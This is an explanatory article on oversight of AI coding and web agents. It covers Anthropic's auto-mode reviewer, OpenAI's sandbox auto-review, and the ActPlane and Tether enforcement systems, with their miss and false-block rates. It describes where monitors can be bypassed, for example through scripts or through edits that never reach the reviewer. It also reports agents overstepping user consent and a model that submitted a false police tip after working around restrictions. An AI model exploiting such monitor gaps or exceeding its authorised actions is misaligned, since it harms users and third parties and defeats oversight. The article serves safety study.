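1. Actions that only read files go ahead, as do commands that match a narrow rule the user has written. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program.
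2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them.
3. The second model checks everything else. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving.
4. A quick check gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model reasons about the case before it decides.
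5. After a block, the agent learns the reason and looks for another way. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring back the human.

Anthropic tested both checks on 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents and on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding the closer look reduced false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

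Whether that is a good trade depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 actions include about ten dangerous ones. The closer look then prevents roughly 800 false blocks but lets through one more dangerous action, so it is worthwhile if that action does less harm than the 800 false blocks would. An action that loses an afternoon's work may meet that condition, but one that loses a customer database does not. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes systems.

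In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model recognised that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change does not authorise overwriting the shared history. The second model therefore shares the agent's weakness in a milder form.

OpenAI puts its reviewer at the boundary of a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company.

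| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Left the sandbox with the reviewer's approval | 713 |
| Blocked, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Blocked, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With prompts alone, users would have had to answer 720 requests instead of three. Trębacz and colleagues also say the agent shouldn't review itself, because its training rewards finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat a request for approval as an obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead.

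An outside test of auto mode produced much worse results than Anthropic's. Researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as asking it to cancel a job or clean up branches. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode allowed 81% of the unsafe actions. Many were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the second model.

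| Reviewer | Test cases | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Clearly dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Auto mode | Actions after deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% |
| Codex Auto-review | Invented overeager actions | 9.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 81% probably overstates the risk in ordinary work, where requests are often clearer. But it is a fair warning that a reviewer can check only what reaches it and does worst when the user leaves the limits of the task vague.

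Auto mode still did far better than the human testers on the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so using both checks would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only a few doubtful cases might do better.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

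### ActPlane: following a command into its scripts

A rule check on tool calls examines the command an agent submits, but may miss what happens afterwards. If an agent runs a script it has written, the check examines only the request to run it, regardless of what the script deletes. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moves the check into the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every file access and program start.

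The researchers first examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. In 81% of the projects, at least one rule depended on earlier actions, such as "run the tests before committing", where committing means recording a change in the project's history. Only about a quarter of the rules that software could check spelled out the exact commands and files. ActPlane therefore has a model fill in the details:

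1. A model reads the rule and the project, and finds out, for example, which command runs the tests.
2. It writes the rule in a small formal language, and ActPlane loads it into the kernel.
3. The kernel labels the agent's program and passes the label on to every program it starts, so a forbidden action inside a script still counts as the agent's.
4. When an action breaks a rule, the kernel blocks it, ends the program responsible or only sends a warning, depending on the rule. The agent also learns what it should have done.

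The rule for tests requires a successful run since the last code edit. The agent may add rules for itself but cannot weaken those in place before it started.

On 190 recorded pieces of coding work, ActPlane led to the right outcome in 75.8%, compared with 45% to 49% for three checks on tool calls. With ActPlane's explanations, the agent ended up complying in 86 of 114 cases that involved a violation, compared with 27 without them. LeanGuard's explanations had much less effect. However, in Zheng and colleagues' test, the same model served as both the agent and the judge, and people reviewed only some of its verdicts.

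Another test used 361 workplace tasks that encourage an agent to do something unsafe, such as leaking passwords or altering financial records. A model wrote rules for each task using only the task's description. Without ActPlane, 106 tasks ended unsafely. ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78 of them (74%). The other 28 involved harmful messages, harmful file contents, or changes inside a separate service such as a database.

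But ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that were safe without it. If that means 16% of the remaining 255, it intervened needlessly about 41 times, or roughly once for every two unsafe actions it stopped. The ratio would be worse in ordinary work, where fewer tasks would end unsafely. If only one task in 100 did and the other rates stayed the same, ActPlane would intervene needlessly about 21 times for each useful intervention. The rules for ordinary tasks might well be less strict, though, because the task descriptions would mention fewer dangerous actions.

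Enforcing rules doesn't always reduce how much work an agent completes. On 21 coding tasks chosen because they contained enforceable rules, ActPlane raised scores for doing what the user had asked by 9.9 points. It slowed the computer by 1.9% to 8.4%.

### Tether: when the same command becomes forbidden

Some commands are safe or unsafe depending on what the agent did earlier. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may read a confidential inventory and upload a status report, but must not upload the inventory. If the agent copies the inventory into the report, the same upload command would leak the inventory.

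Tether, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, handles each command as follows:

1. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the real files and holds back any network traffic.
2. It watches what the command asks of the operating system, and infers whether it has read, copied or uploaded anything.
3. It checks these actions against rules written in Lean. When a file marked "sensitive" is copied, the copy receives the same mark.
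4. If the rules permit everything, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

In the example, Tether allows the first upload and the copying, then blocks the second upload. It would do the same if the agent had moved the inventory through several temporary files first.

Tether cannot track how a program uses the data it reads. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as if it may contain data from the first, which causes some false blocks. These false blocks affected 2.3% of harmless tasks on one benchmark and 5.0% on another. These rates are per task, so they are not directly comparable with auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4% per action. At that rate, the chance of at least one false block over 100 independent actions is 33%.

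Tether stopped every attack whose actions it could trace. It cannot trace changes inside a running database in detail, so it would have to either block all contact with the database or leave it open to a deletion like the one at Replit. ActPlane has a similar gap. A simpler way to prevent such a deletion is to give the agent a password that lets it read the live database but not change it.

### The false tip to the police

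Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that in most cases Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

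In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them nearly 12 weeks later.

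Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model filled in the form easily but failed to recognise that a made-up sighting could mislead a murder investigation. Someone could add forms to the list, but the next mistake may involve something else nobody thought to forbid.

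Better models may not solve this. In Anthropic's experience, more capable models misread situations less often but are also better at finding ways around unwritten restrictions to reach a goal. The company is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Meanwhile, it has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches these actions. Switching off access would have stopped the false tip without anyone having to foresee it, but it also rules out every test that needs a live website.
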